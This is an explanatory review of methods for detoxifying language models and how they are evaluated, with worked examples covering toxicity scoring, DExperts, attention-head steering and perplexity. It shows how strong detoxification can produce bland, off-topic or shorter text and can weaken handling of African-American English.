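# Hidden costs of detoxifying language models: degenerate text and lost coverage of marginalized groups

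## How language models are detoxified and how success is scored

Detoxification means changing a language model, its training data or its decoding so that toxic output becomes rarer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Decoding repeatedly picks a token using those probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers train these models on more web text than anyone could read, and the models learn to reproduce the insults, slurs and threats it contains. Much of the founding research dates from 2019 to 2021 and used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The numbers from that research are out of date for current models, but later work still relies on its definitions and scoring methods.

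### What counts as toxic

The definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free text classifier that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

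Researchers disagree about how to interpret a Perspective API score. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, read it the same way, but warned that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5, since the higher score reflects only greater certainty. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, dispute the probability reading because Jigsaw normalized the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, a mix that hardly any real body of text has. Their objection seems right, and the effect can be large. If the score is perfectly calibrated for the half-and-half set, but only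 one text in twenty is toxic in the material being scored, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.11.

Some evidence also suggests that the score works less well on machine output than on human writing. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and their judgments correlated with the score at 0.83 on the web documents but only 0.65 on the outputs. Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 rescoring of one fixed set of prompts in which the number labeled toxic fell by 49 percent, so toxicity scores that different teams collected in different years cannot safely be compared.

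### The RealToxicityPrompts test

That set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, became the standard test. Gehman and colleagues built it from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked from Reddit, with 25,000 from each of four ranges of toxicity score. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, which averages about 12 tokens, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic (they score 0.5 or more), and about 77,000 are not. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every continuation.

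Two figures summarize the result. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, in a test with two prompts whose highest scores were 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and the toxicity probability 0.5.

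GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic prompts. Both metrics depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are far higher than the rate at which individual continuations are toxic. A model that produced a toxic continuation 2.6 percent of the time on every prompt would have a toxicity probability of 0.48.

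Welbl and colleagues observed that the 20-token limit can leave too little context for a judgment, and can cut off an innocent word so that its first letters look like a swearword. They repeated their automatic tests with longer samples and trimmed incomplete sentences, and the overall results changed little.

### The families of method

One way to detoxify a finished language model is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), in which developers train it further on non-toxic text in the hope of erasing what it learned from toxic text. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 documents, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23.

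Another approach is to filter the data before training a model. Welbl and colleagues scored the documents of C4, a large web corpus, with Perspective, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained new 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents.

Output filtering leaves the model unchanged. The system samples several continuations, scores them with a toxicity classifier and returns one with a low toxicity score. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, sampled ten continuations and kept the least toxic, while Welbl and colleagues sampled at most four and stopped early if one scored below 0.01.

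The plug and play language model, or PPLM, steers a model by shifting its hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes the next token) during generation. A small classifier takes these states as input, and its gradient gives the direction in which to shift them to make the text less toxic. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Plug and Play Language Models* and warned that such steering, left unchecked, quickly produces improbable and unrealistic text. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions and mixed the original probabilities back in before choosing each token.

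*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the next-token probabilities instead. It uses a second, smaller model, trained on labeled text, to estimate for each candidate token the probability that the text including that token is non-toxic. It then multiplies the original model's probability for the token by that estimate raised to a power, ω, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. DExperts, covered in a worked example below, reweights the same probabilities with two extra models.

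Preference tuning is the usual way to detoxify chat models. People or another model compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. An answer can lose a comparison for many reasons besides toxicity, so the effect of detoxification is harder to isolate than with a dedicated filter.

Developers can also edit a model's activations or weights directly. To edit activations, they average the difference between the model's hidden states on toxic and non-toxic text, treat the result as a "toxic direction" and subtract some multiple of it during generation. A weight edit makes a lasting change to the model, for instance by subtracting part of the weight change that training on toxic text would cause.

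Nearly all of these methods have a steering strength, a setting that controls how strongly they suppress toxic text. In DAPT it is the length of the extra training, in a filter it is the threshold, and in GeDi it is the power ω. These settings have no common scale, so "strong" detoxification under one method isn't comparable to "strong" detoxification under another. All the methods also rely on people or, most often, classifiers to identify toxic text, and these classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless text by and about minorities.

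### DExperts, worked through

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained two helpers for an existing "base" model. They fine-tuned the "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had. At every step each of the three models computes logits, which are raw scores, one per token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each and divides by the total. DExperts draws the next token from

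softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z stands for the logits of the base model, z⁺ for those of the expert, z⁻ for those of the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. Put differently, the method multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and rescales.

This example uses the prompt "The referee was a complete", a vocabulary of three words, and invented logits. The last three columns give the probability of each word as α increases.

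| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| novice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| breakfast | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

When α is 0, the base model is unchanged and "idiot" is the most likely word. At 1, the most likely word is "novice", which is milder and still makes sense. At 2, it is "breakfast", which is hardly toxic but has nothing to do with referees. The formula boosts words that are more typical of harmless comments than of toxic ones, and when α is large enough, that boost can outweigh the low probability the base model gives a word.

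Liu and colleagues guarded against this failure by discarding every token outside the base model's nucleus before applying the correction. The nucleus is the smallest set of the model's most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, "idiot" and "novice" together reach 0.96, so "breakfast" is discarded, and "novice" has a probability of 0.95 at α = 2. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the nucleus can include many dull or ill-fitting ones. Even with this safeguard, the team observed a trade-off between detoxification and fluency before settling on α = 2.0.

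### Loss and perplexity

To detect such a trade-off, evaluators must measure something besides toxicity, usually the model's loss or a metric derived from it. The loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text's tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

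Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. Their average, the loss, is 1.50, and the perplexity is about 4.5. Now suppose detoxification cuts the third probability from 0.1 to 0.001, perhaps because the third token is the word "gay", and leaves the others unchanged. The loss rises to 2.65 and the perplexity to about 14. The increase of 1.15 in the loss is called the loss gap. Evaluators compute it over a whole set of human-written texts. It allows a fairer comparison between groups than the raw loss does, because some kinds of text were already harder for the original model to predict.

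Papers use "perplexity" for two different measurements. Xu and colleagues measured held-out perplexity by running detoxified models over human-written tweets, without generating any text. Held-out perplexity rises when a model gets worse at predicting human text. Liu and colleagues measured external perplexity by having their detoxified models write continuations and computing the perplexity of those continuations under GPT-2 XL, a larger model. External perplexity serves as a measure of fluency and rises when the output becomes less predictable to the separate model. A method can change one measurement without changing the other. For example, output filtering may well change which text a user receives, but, as Xu and colleagues point out, it leaves held-out perplexity unchanged because it acts only after the model has produced its text.

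### Whose text the model can handle

Held-out perplexity depends on whose text an evaluator picks. African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not necessarily that she is working now. The studies compare AAE with text labeled White-Aligned English (WAE). Xu and colleagues paired AAE tweets with WAE equivalents, so that the dialect changes while the content stays roughly constant. They also collected tweets with identity mentions, which are words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a minority group, whatever the tone. Dialect coverage is a model's ability to handle text in a given dialect, and topic coverage is its ability to handle and produce text about a given group or subject. A model can lose either one without changing how it handles standard English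 on neutral subjects.

The toxicity metrics measure none of this. When Welbl and colleagues combined their strictest training filter with output filtering, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.01. A model that answered every prompt with the same polite sentence would do at least as well. The 0.01 alone doesn't show how closely the detoxified model resembles that one, whether its continuations still follow from their prompts, or whether it can still complete a tweet in AAE or a sentence about a gay couple. This raises the question of what a lower toxicity score leaves unmeasured and how an evaluator can measure it.

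## How a toxicity score can improve while the text gets worse

If a model answers every prompt with "Thank you for sharing your thoughts," and Perspective gives that sentence a score of 0.02, the model has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.02 and a toxicity probability of 0, on toxic and non-toxic prompts alike. The strongest system that Welbl and colleagues built, which combined a filtered training set, output filtering and PPLM, had higher scores on toxic prompts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.25 and a toxicity probability of 0.08.

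No real method reduces a model to one stock sentence, but a method can improve its score by making the model's text less varied. One reason is that toxicity probability is measured over 25 continuations per prompt. A model that writes a toxic continuation 2.6 percent of the time has a toxicity probability of 0.48 if its 25 continuations are independent of one another. Suppose another model is toxic just as often but writes the same continuation 25 times for any given prompt. All 25 are then toxic on 2.6 percent of prompts and none are toxic on the rest, so its toxicity probability is 0.026, about eighteen times lower. Yet a user who reads one reply would see toxic text equally often with either model.

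### Three routes to a lower score

Text is degenerate if it is repetitive, bland, off-topic or disfluent, whatever its toxicity score. Detoxified models produce such text when they become bland, change the subject or write ungrammatically. Xu and colleagues printed continuations of a single tweet, in a WAE and an AAE version, that illustrate all three failures. The tweet's writer confronts a man for disrespecting a woman and tells him, in the WAE version, "I may be a virgin". The original GPT-2 continued with a sexual invitation that is vulgar but follows from the prompt. These few samples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

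Text becomes bland when safe, common words displace everything else. After DAPT, the model continued the WAE tweet with "but that he must not be and he did not care what I did", which consists of plain words and tells the reader almost nothing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at some point in a text the original model gives a probability of 0.4 to plain words such as "not" and "that", 0.2 to vivid but harmless words, and 0.4 to insults. A detoxification method then cuts the probability of insults to a tenth and that of vivid words to half. This leaves 0.4, 0.1 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07. Insults are now rare, as intended, but plain words have gone from twice as likely as vivid ones to four times as likely.

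Toxicity classifiers react to more than insults, so a detoxification method can lower the score by penalizing vivid words. Welbl and colleagues list outputs of a heavily filtered model to which Perspective gave high scores, and most of them look harmless. A description of an India pale ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and bassoon scored 0.95. A sentence made up of pronouns and auxiliary verbs contains far fewer words that a classifier might react to. DAPT uses no classifier during generation, but its further training on harmless comments has a similar effect because it raises the probability of the words those comments use most.

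Changing the subject lowers the toxicity score when the prompt is about something that often comes up in toxic comments, such as sex or harassment. A continuation that stays on such a subject tends to contain words that a classifier has learned to associate with toxicity. In the AAE version of the tweet, the writer says "I might be a Virgin". The model with PPLM continued with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'", and the model after DAPT continued with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". Both continuations are passable English but unrelated to the confrontation.

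Output filtering is the clearest example of this mechanism because it only selects among texts the original model wrote. Suppose 30 percent of a model's continuations of some prompt drift off topic and score 0.05 for toxicity, while the other 70 percent stay on topic and score between 0.2 and 0.7. A filter that samples ten continuations and returns the least toxic will return an off-topic one whenever the sample contains at least one. This raises the share of off-topic outputs from 30 percent to 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰), although the model itself hasn't changed.

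Text becomes disfluent when steering outweighs the probabilities that keep it grammatical. With GeDi, the model continued the AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.5 to "that", which fits the sentence, and 0.001 to "vistors", which doesn't, so "that" is 500 times more likely. Suppose GeDi's smaller model puts the probability of a non-toxic text at 0.80 with "that" and 0.99 with "vistors". GeDi then multiplies the odds of "vistors" against "that" by (0.99/0.80) to the power ω, its steering strength. When ω is 0.3, this factor is 1.07 and makes no practical difference. When ω is 30, GeDi's default, the factor is about 600, and "vistors" becomes more likely than "that".

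Methods that shift hidden states, such as PPLM, carry the same risk, because a model uses the same states to compute both the grammar and the tone of its next words. The three kinds of damage also overlap. The line about "vistors" is both off-topic and ungrammatical, and a model that no longer follows the prompt may well produce bland filler.

### What human raters found

To find out whether people notice such damage, Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts. GPT-2 medium continued them for 30 tokens, either in its original form or detoxified with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi or output filtering. For each prompt, three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared an original continuation with a detoxified one and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more topical and which was closer to the prompt in style.

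The instructions defined a topical continuation as one that is relevant to the prompt and follows logically from it. Style covered tone, word choice, grammar and sentence structure, so a colloquial prompt called for a colloquial continuation. For fluency, the instructions were to choose the more coherent continuation, with a warning that continuations might not be grammatical.

The crowdworkers found all four methods less toxic than the original GPT-2, although output filtering did poorly because GPT-2 rarely wrote a non-toxic continuation of a toxic prompt. More than 80 percent of the crowdworkers found GeDi less topical than the original model, and the crowdworkers rated every method except DAPT as less fluent. The lower fluency rating for output filtering is odd, since the original GPT-2 wrote every text that the filter returned. The least toxic of ten samples may tend to be badly written,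 but it seems at least as likely that the crowdworkers, who had been told to look for coherence, counted a change of subject as a loss of fluency.

Ratings for topicality, fluency and style were all lower on AAE prompts than on WAE prompts, and the gap was largest for topicality. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for topicality only half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. If the 80 percent figure combines equal numbers of choices from the two dialects, they chose GeDi for topicality less than about 27 percent of the time on WAE prompts and less than about 13 percent of the time on AAE prompts. Each choice was between a detoxified model and the original model on the same prompt, so GPT-2's existing weakness on AAE can't by itself explain the gap.

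With 50 prompts per dialect, the standard error of a method's win rate can be as high as 7 percentage points, so the agreement across methods and questions is more convincing than any single comparison. Xu and colleagues also note that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE and misjudge it as toxic. These crowdworkers might prefer a continuation in standard English over a good one in AAE. Since detoxification pushes a model toward standard English, that preference would favor the detoxified models, and the true loss on AAE prompts could be larger than the ratings suggest.

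Human toxicity ratings can also reward a model for changing the subject. In a sample question that Xu and colleagues showed to crowdworkers, the prompt is a string of abuse. One continuation continues the abuse, and the other apologizes to sports fans for two lost games. Anyone asked which is less toxic has to pick the apology. It makes no sense as a reply, but crowdworkers can report that only in the separate question about topicality.

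Liu and colleagues got a better result for DExperts. They compared it with GPT-2 Large, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using two pairs of continuations per prompt for each model. This gave 240 comparisons with each model, and three crowdworkers judged each comparison. The crowdworkers rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, even though its output was harder for a larger language model to predict. They rated DExperts less toxic 10 percent more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic.

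That difference looks small next to the automatically measured drop in toxicity probability, from 0.52 to 0.13. The two results are compatible because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the crowdworkers compared single continuations, most of which are harmless with or without detoxification. Quoting only the automatic result therefore exaggerates how much a typical continuation improves, while a loss of topicality can affect every continuation.

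Welbl and colleagues collected absolute ratings of 300 continuations from each version of their 1.4-billion-parameter model. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each continuation, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether it was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The undetoxified model averaged 0.98 for both grammar and comprehensibility and 0.92 for consistency, where 1 is the best possible score.

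Detoxification hardly changed these averages. The model that combined the strictest training filter with output filtering scored lowest, at 0.97 for grammar, 0.97 for comprehensibility and 0.89 for consistency. PPLM alone scored 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. Grammar and comprehensibility differed from the undetoxified model by at most 1 point. The largest change in consistency was a 4-point improvement, and the largest decline was 3 points. (The paper's text assigns the 4 points to grammar, but its table of ratings shows them under consistency.)

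### Why the ratings disagree

The three studies, all from 2021, differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Welbl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 Large | Their own model with 1.4 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Half-tweets, 50 in AAE and 50 in WAE | 120 non-toxic web prompts | Web prompts, a quarter of them toxic |
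| Continuations | 30 tokens | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, trimmed to whole sentences |
| Raters' task | Choose between two texts | Compare two texts | Rate one text at a time |
| Fluency or grammar after detoxification | Worse, except with DAPT | Equal to GPT-2 (DExperts) | Almost unchanged |

Part of the disagreement comes from the question raters are asked. Imagine 100 prompts on which both the original and the detoxified model write acceptable sentences, but the detoxified one is vaguer on 80 of them. A rater who must choose the better text will prefer the original model 80 times. A rater who must say whether each text is grammatical will answer "yes" 200 times, and the models will tie. Welbl and colleagues warn that measuring toxicity through comparisons can emphasize minor changes to texts that were already non-toxic. Likewise, a win rate of 80 percent shows that readers can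 see a difference, but not whether it matters to them.

In the study by Welbl and colleagues, though, the absolute ratings seem to have missed a substantial decline. The team also tested their models on LAMBADA, which requires a model to use a long passage of context to predict a word. With the strictest training filter, accuracy fell from 50.1 percent to 34.9 percent, below the 41.9 percent scored by an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Yet the filtered model's consistency rating fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The undetoxified model was already so close to the top of the scale that the ratings could hardly separate good text from passable text. None of the questions concerned blandness, either. The model that always answers "Thank you for sharing your thoughts" would get full marks for grammar and comprehensibility, and only the question about consistency could detect the problem.

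The form of the question can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare pairs, and DExperts matched GPT-2 for fluency. The methods and their steering strengths also matter. DExperts had its nucleus safeguard and a strength chosen with fluency in mind, whereas Xu and colleagues took their settings from the original papers. For their perplexity tests, they reduced GeDi's ω from 30 to 0.3 because the default made its perplexity nearly infinite, but they mention no such reduction for the human ratings. Their crowdworkers therefore probably saw GeDi at full strength, so the ratings are weak evidence about milder settings.

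Two of the studies filtered outputs, but Xu and colleagues chose among ten samples and Welbl and colleagues among at most four. In the earlier example, where 30 percent of continuations drift off the subject, choosing among ten yields a drifting one 97 percent of the time, and choosing among four yields one 76 percent of the time. Both are large increases, but the weaker filter changes the model's behavior less.

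The prompts also help explain why Xu and colleagues found a greater loss of quality than Liu and colleagues or Welbl and colleagues. Xu and colleagues trained their detoxification methods on comments from news sites and tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this mismatch accounts for some of the loss. A model also has more to avoid when it continues a tweet about sex or a fight than when it continues a sentence from an ordinary web page. Liu and colleagues excluded toxic prompts, and neither they nor Welbl and colleagues included a set of AAE prompts in these quality ratings to test the fluency of continuations. Their reassuring results therefore cover ordinary web English and can't refute the finding that quality drops further on AAE.

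The PPLM result of Welbl and colleagues needs a further correction because PPLM sometimes produces degenerate text, and the team removed such samples before the annotators saw them, following the original PPLM paper. For each sample, they counted the different one-, two- and three-word sequences and divided each count by the length of the text. They averaged the three resulting values, called distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, and discarded the sample if the average was below 0.5. For example, the twelve-word text "the man said the man said the man said the man said" contains three different words, three different pairs and three different triples, so each value is 3/12, or 0.25, and the filter removes it.

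A user of the model would have received the discarded samples. If annotators had given them a consistency score of 0, removing only about 4 percent of samples would be enough to raise a true average of 0.92 to the reported 0.96, and PPLM's apparent advantage over the undetoxified model would disappear. Welbl and colleagues call such samples occasional, which is compatible with 4 percent. The filter also catches only repetition. GeDi's line about "vistors" has seven different words in a row and averages 0.86, so it would pass easily.

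No study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The most plausible reading is that GPT-2-era models could still write correct English on ordinary web prompts after careful detoxification, but that strong settings or unfamiliar prompts made their text less coherent. Ratings of grammar alone would miss most of that loss of coherence.

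### Over-steering in newer models

Research on newer models shows the trade-off more directly, because it reports results at several steering strengths. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by editing their attention heads, the units in a language model that pass information between tokens. They first estimated, for each head, the probability that a text would be toxic with the head's signal present and non-toxic without it. They then selected the heads with the highest estimates. During generation, they shifted the output of each selected head by

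α · σ · v

where v is the average difference between the head's output on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is the amount by which the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α is a multiplier. Steering strength here has two components, α and the number of heads.

For the following results, the models had to continue toxic sentences from the ParaDetox data set. Toxicity is the average score from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, so the values aren't comparable with Perspective's. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the fluency of each output as 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward text or 2 for fluent text.

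| Model | Heads edited | α | Toxicity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | none | – | 0.475 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 0.310 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | none | – | 0.456 | 1.97 |
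| Qwen-7B | 36 | 5 | 0.381 | 1.98 |
| Qwen-7B | 72 | 10 | 0.439 | 1.88 |

A ranking by toxicity alone would put the two least fluent systems first and second. Mistral's average fluency of 0.30 on this scale means that GPT-4o-mini judged at least 70 percent of its outputs to be gibberish. For LLaMA at its strongest setting, the share was at least 55 percent. Wang and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend moderate settings, which reduce toxicity less but preserve most of the fluency.

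For LLaMA-3-8B on one data set, they state that quality degrades only under aggressive steering, with α at 10 and 36 heads. The claim applies to a variant of the method that computes the direction v afresh for each prompt from similar training examples. These thresholds don't carry over to other models. Mistral broke down at an α of 5 with 18 heads on ParaDetox. On a data set of implicit hate speech, it broke down with only 10 heads, and its fluency fell to 0.57. Qwen barely reacted to the same kind of change, and its toxicity was higher at the strongest setting than at a moderate one. Because a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another, an evaluator has to test several strengths on the model in question.

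Even moderate steering may make a model worse. On a third data set, ToxiGen, the fluency score at the recommended settings rose for LLaMA but fell by 0.16 to 0.22 points for the other three models. The scores vary enough between runs that these changes could be noise. LLaMA's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 51.4 percent to 46.7 percent with 36 heads and an α of 5, so a fluency score may not reflect all the damage from steering.

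Wang and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human ratings on 60 prompts, again using LLaMA at that moderate setting. Average fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2, and the share of outputs rated toxic fell from 0.240 to 0.184. The two raters didn't know which system had written which text, but both had co-written the paper, and they saw none of the over-steered outputs. The ratings support the claim that moderate steering keeps most of the fluency. GPT-4o-mini's reliability on badly damaged text is untested, although "gibberish" is easier to judge correctly than finer distinctions.

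### Shorter replies

Detoxified models can also lower their toxicity scores by writing less. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) detoxified training data by instructing a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rephrase hateful sentences in a harmless way. During rewriting, the system suppressed tokens to which a smaller model, trained on the hateful sentences, assigned a much higher probability than Qwen2.5-3B did. It generated 18 candidates for each sentence and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity in meaning to the original. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on a sample of 640 rewritten texts.

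On prompts about the kinds of groups that the rewritten texts covered, the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, fell from 0.54 to 0.18 after this training, again as measured by Detoxify. The model's continuations also became shorter, even though the rewritten texts were slightly longer than the originals, averaging 35.6 words against 34.0. In some cases the model produced only an end marker, so the reply was empty.

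Shortening continuations reduces toxicity metrics even if a model's choice of words stays the same. Suppose again that a model writes a toxic continuation 2.6 percent of the time, with the risk spread evenly over the 20 tokens. If its continuations shrink to 10 tokens, about 1.3 percent of them are toxic, and its toxicity probability falls from 0.48 to 0.28. Empty replies lower it further, since they can't contain an insult. GPT2-XL also wrote significantly fewer toxic words per thousand tokens, which shortening alone would not explain. The training did change what the model writes, but an unknown part of the drop in toxicity probability probably comes from its writing less.

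Whether this counts as a collapse depends on which abilities are tested. Shao and colleagues report that GPT2-XL's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 31.8 to 30.8 percent, and they conclude that the training largely preserved the model's abilities. This is weak evidence, because random guessing among four answers already gives 25 percent. The larger LLaMA2-7B offers a better check, and its accuracy fell from 40.9 to 38.6 percent. These results count against a general breakdown, but a multiple-choice test doesn't require a model to write anything, so a model that could no longer sustain a paragraph could still pass it.

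Shao and colleagues found no refusals or stock answers when they reviewed the rewritten training texts, but they concede that strong detoxification can make a model's outputs more conservative or template-like and can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and other features of style. They relied mainly on automatic metrics to assess quality and leave systematic human evaluation to future work. Anyone repeating the experiment could easily start by measuring the length of the outputs. If the average length or the share of non-empty replies has fallen, the evaluator can cut the original model's continuations to the same lengths and score them again to see how much of the apparent detoxification comes from brevity.

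## Measuring fluency with another model's perplexity

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so detoxification papers usually also estimate fluency automatically, often with external perplexity. The detoxified model continues a set of prompts, and a separate language model, the scorer, computes the perplexity of each continuation given its prompt. The evaluator averages these perplexities and compares the result with the original model's average on the same prompts.

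The measure is still in use. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) follows the DExperts setup and plots toxicity against "fluency perplexity" for models as recent as Qwen3-4B.

### Choices that change the number

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score text by GPT-2 Large, a smaller model that OpenAI trained on the same web pages. This gives the original model an advantage, because its writing resembles what the scorer learned to predict, and any change of style counts against the detoxified version. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the measure as a proxy for how far a model deviates from the original. A scorer from another model family produces numbers on a different scale, partly because it splits text into tokens differently.

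The evaluator also has to decide whether to give the scorer the prompt. Suppose the prompt is about a referee and the continuation describes breakfast in good English. The change of subject raises perplexity if the scorer is given the prompt, because the first words about breakfast are then improbable, but has no effect otherwise. Some evaluators might also include the prompt's tokens in the average, which dilutes any difference between the models. If detoxification raises the average loss of a 20-token continuation by 0.3, its perplexity rises by 35 percent. If the average also includes a 12-token prompt, perplexity rises by only 21 percent. The phrase "perplexity of generated continuations" fits more than one of these procedures, so an evaluator should state which one applies.

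Perplexity also depends on the sampling settings. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, while Saglam and Kalogerias used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature is the number that divides the logits before the softmax, and a value as low as 0.1 makes the most probable token almost certain to be chosen. The resulting text is more predictable and has a lower perplexity, whether or not the model has been detoxified.

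Text length strongly affects perplexity. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 texts from carefully selected Wikipedia articles. All the texts were well written, so a sound measure of quality should have given them similar scores. But most texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. The scoring model has little context for a text's opening words, and those words make up much of the average in a short text. A prompt supplies some context, but 20-token continuations are still well inside the unstable range.

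The length of the generated text can reverse a comparison between two models. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LTLA, a method that reweights each candidate token by an estimate of how toxic the rest of the text will become. In the main comparison, LTLA had a perplexity of 29.81 and the original GPT-2 Large had 25.57. When both wrote 1,000 tokens, LTLA scored 13.65 and the original scored 13.74.

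The shorter replies that Shao and colleagues observed after detoxification could therefore raise perplexity without any loss of fluency. Perplexity can't be computed for an empty reply because it has no tokens, so an evaluator who leaves empty replies out of the average hides the model's failure to respond.

The last choice is how to average perplexity across texts. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few strange texts can dominate the mean. For the Wikipedia texts, the mean was 412 and the standard deviation 3,546. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of every text once, the mean fell to 235, although perplexity rose for 70 percent of the texts. The median resists outliers but can miss serious damage. If 40 percent of a model's outputs turn into gibberish, the median output may still be readable. A third method is to average the losses and then exponentiate. For 99 continuations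 with a perplexity of 20 and one with 3,000, the mean is about 50, the median is 20, and the exponentiated average loss is 21. Reporting the median with a high percentile, such as the 95th, would show both the typical text and the worst ones.

### Reading the published tables

Liu and colleagues reported mean perplexities of 25.45 for GPT-2 Large, 31.21 for DAPT, 32.41 for DExperts with its largest helper models, and 60.03 for GeDi. DExperts' perplexity is 27 percent higher than GPT-2 Large's, yet crowdworkers rated the two as equally fluent, so an increase of that size is weak evidence of damage. GeDi's perplexity is more than double GPT-2 Large's, which is much stronger evidence and agrees with the poor ratings that Xu and colleagues collected. But a mean doesn't show whether all of GeDi's text got somewhat worse or a small share of it became gibberish.

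Later papers copied these numbers into tables beside new ones, which makes them harder to interpret. Quark, the method of Lu and colleagues, repeatedly samples text from a model, sorts the samples into groups by toxicity score, labels each sample with a token for its group, and trains the model on the labeled text. At test time, the evaluator supplies the token for the least toxic group. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Yidou-Weng and colleagues added DPO (direct preference optimization), a form of preference tuning. The three papers report the following perplexities.

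| System | 2021, Liu | 2022, Lu | 2026, Yidou-Weng |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, not detoxified | 25.45 | 11.31 | 25.57 |
| DAPT | 31.21 | 31.21 | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 32.41 | 32.41 |
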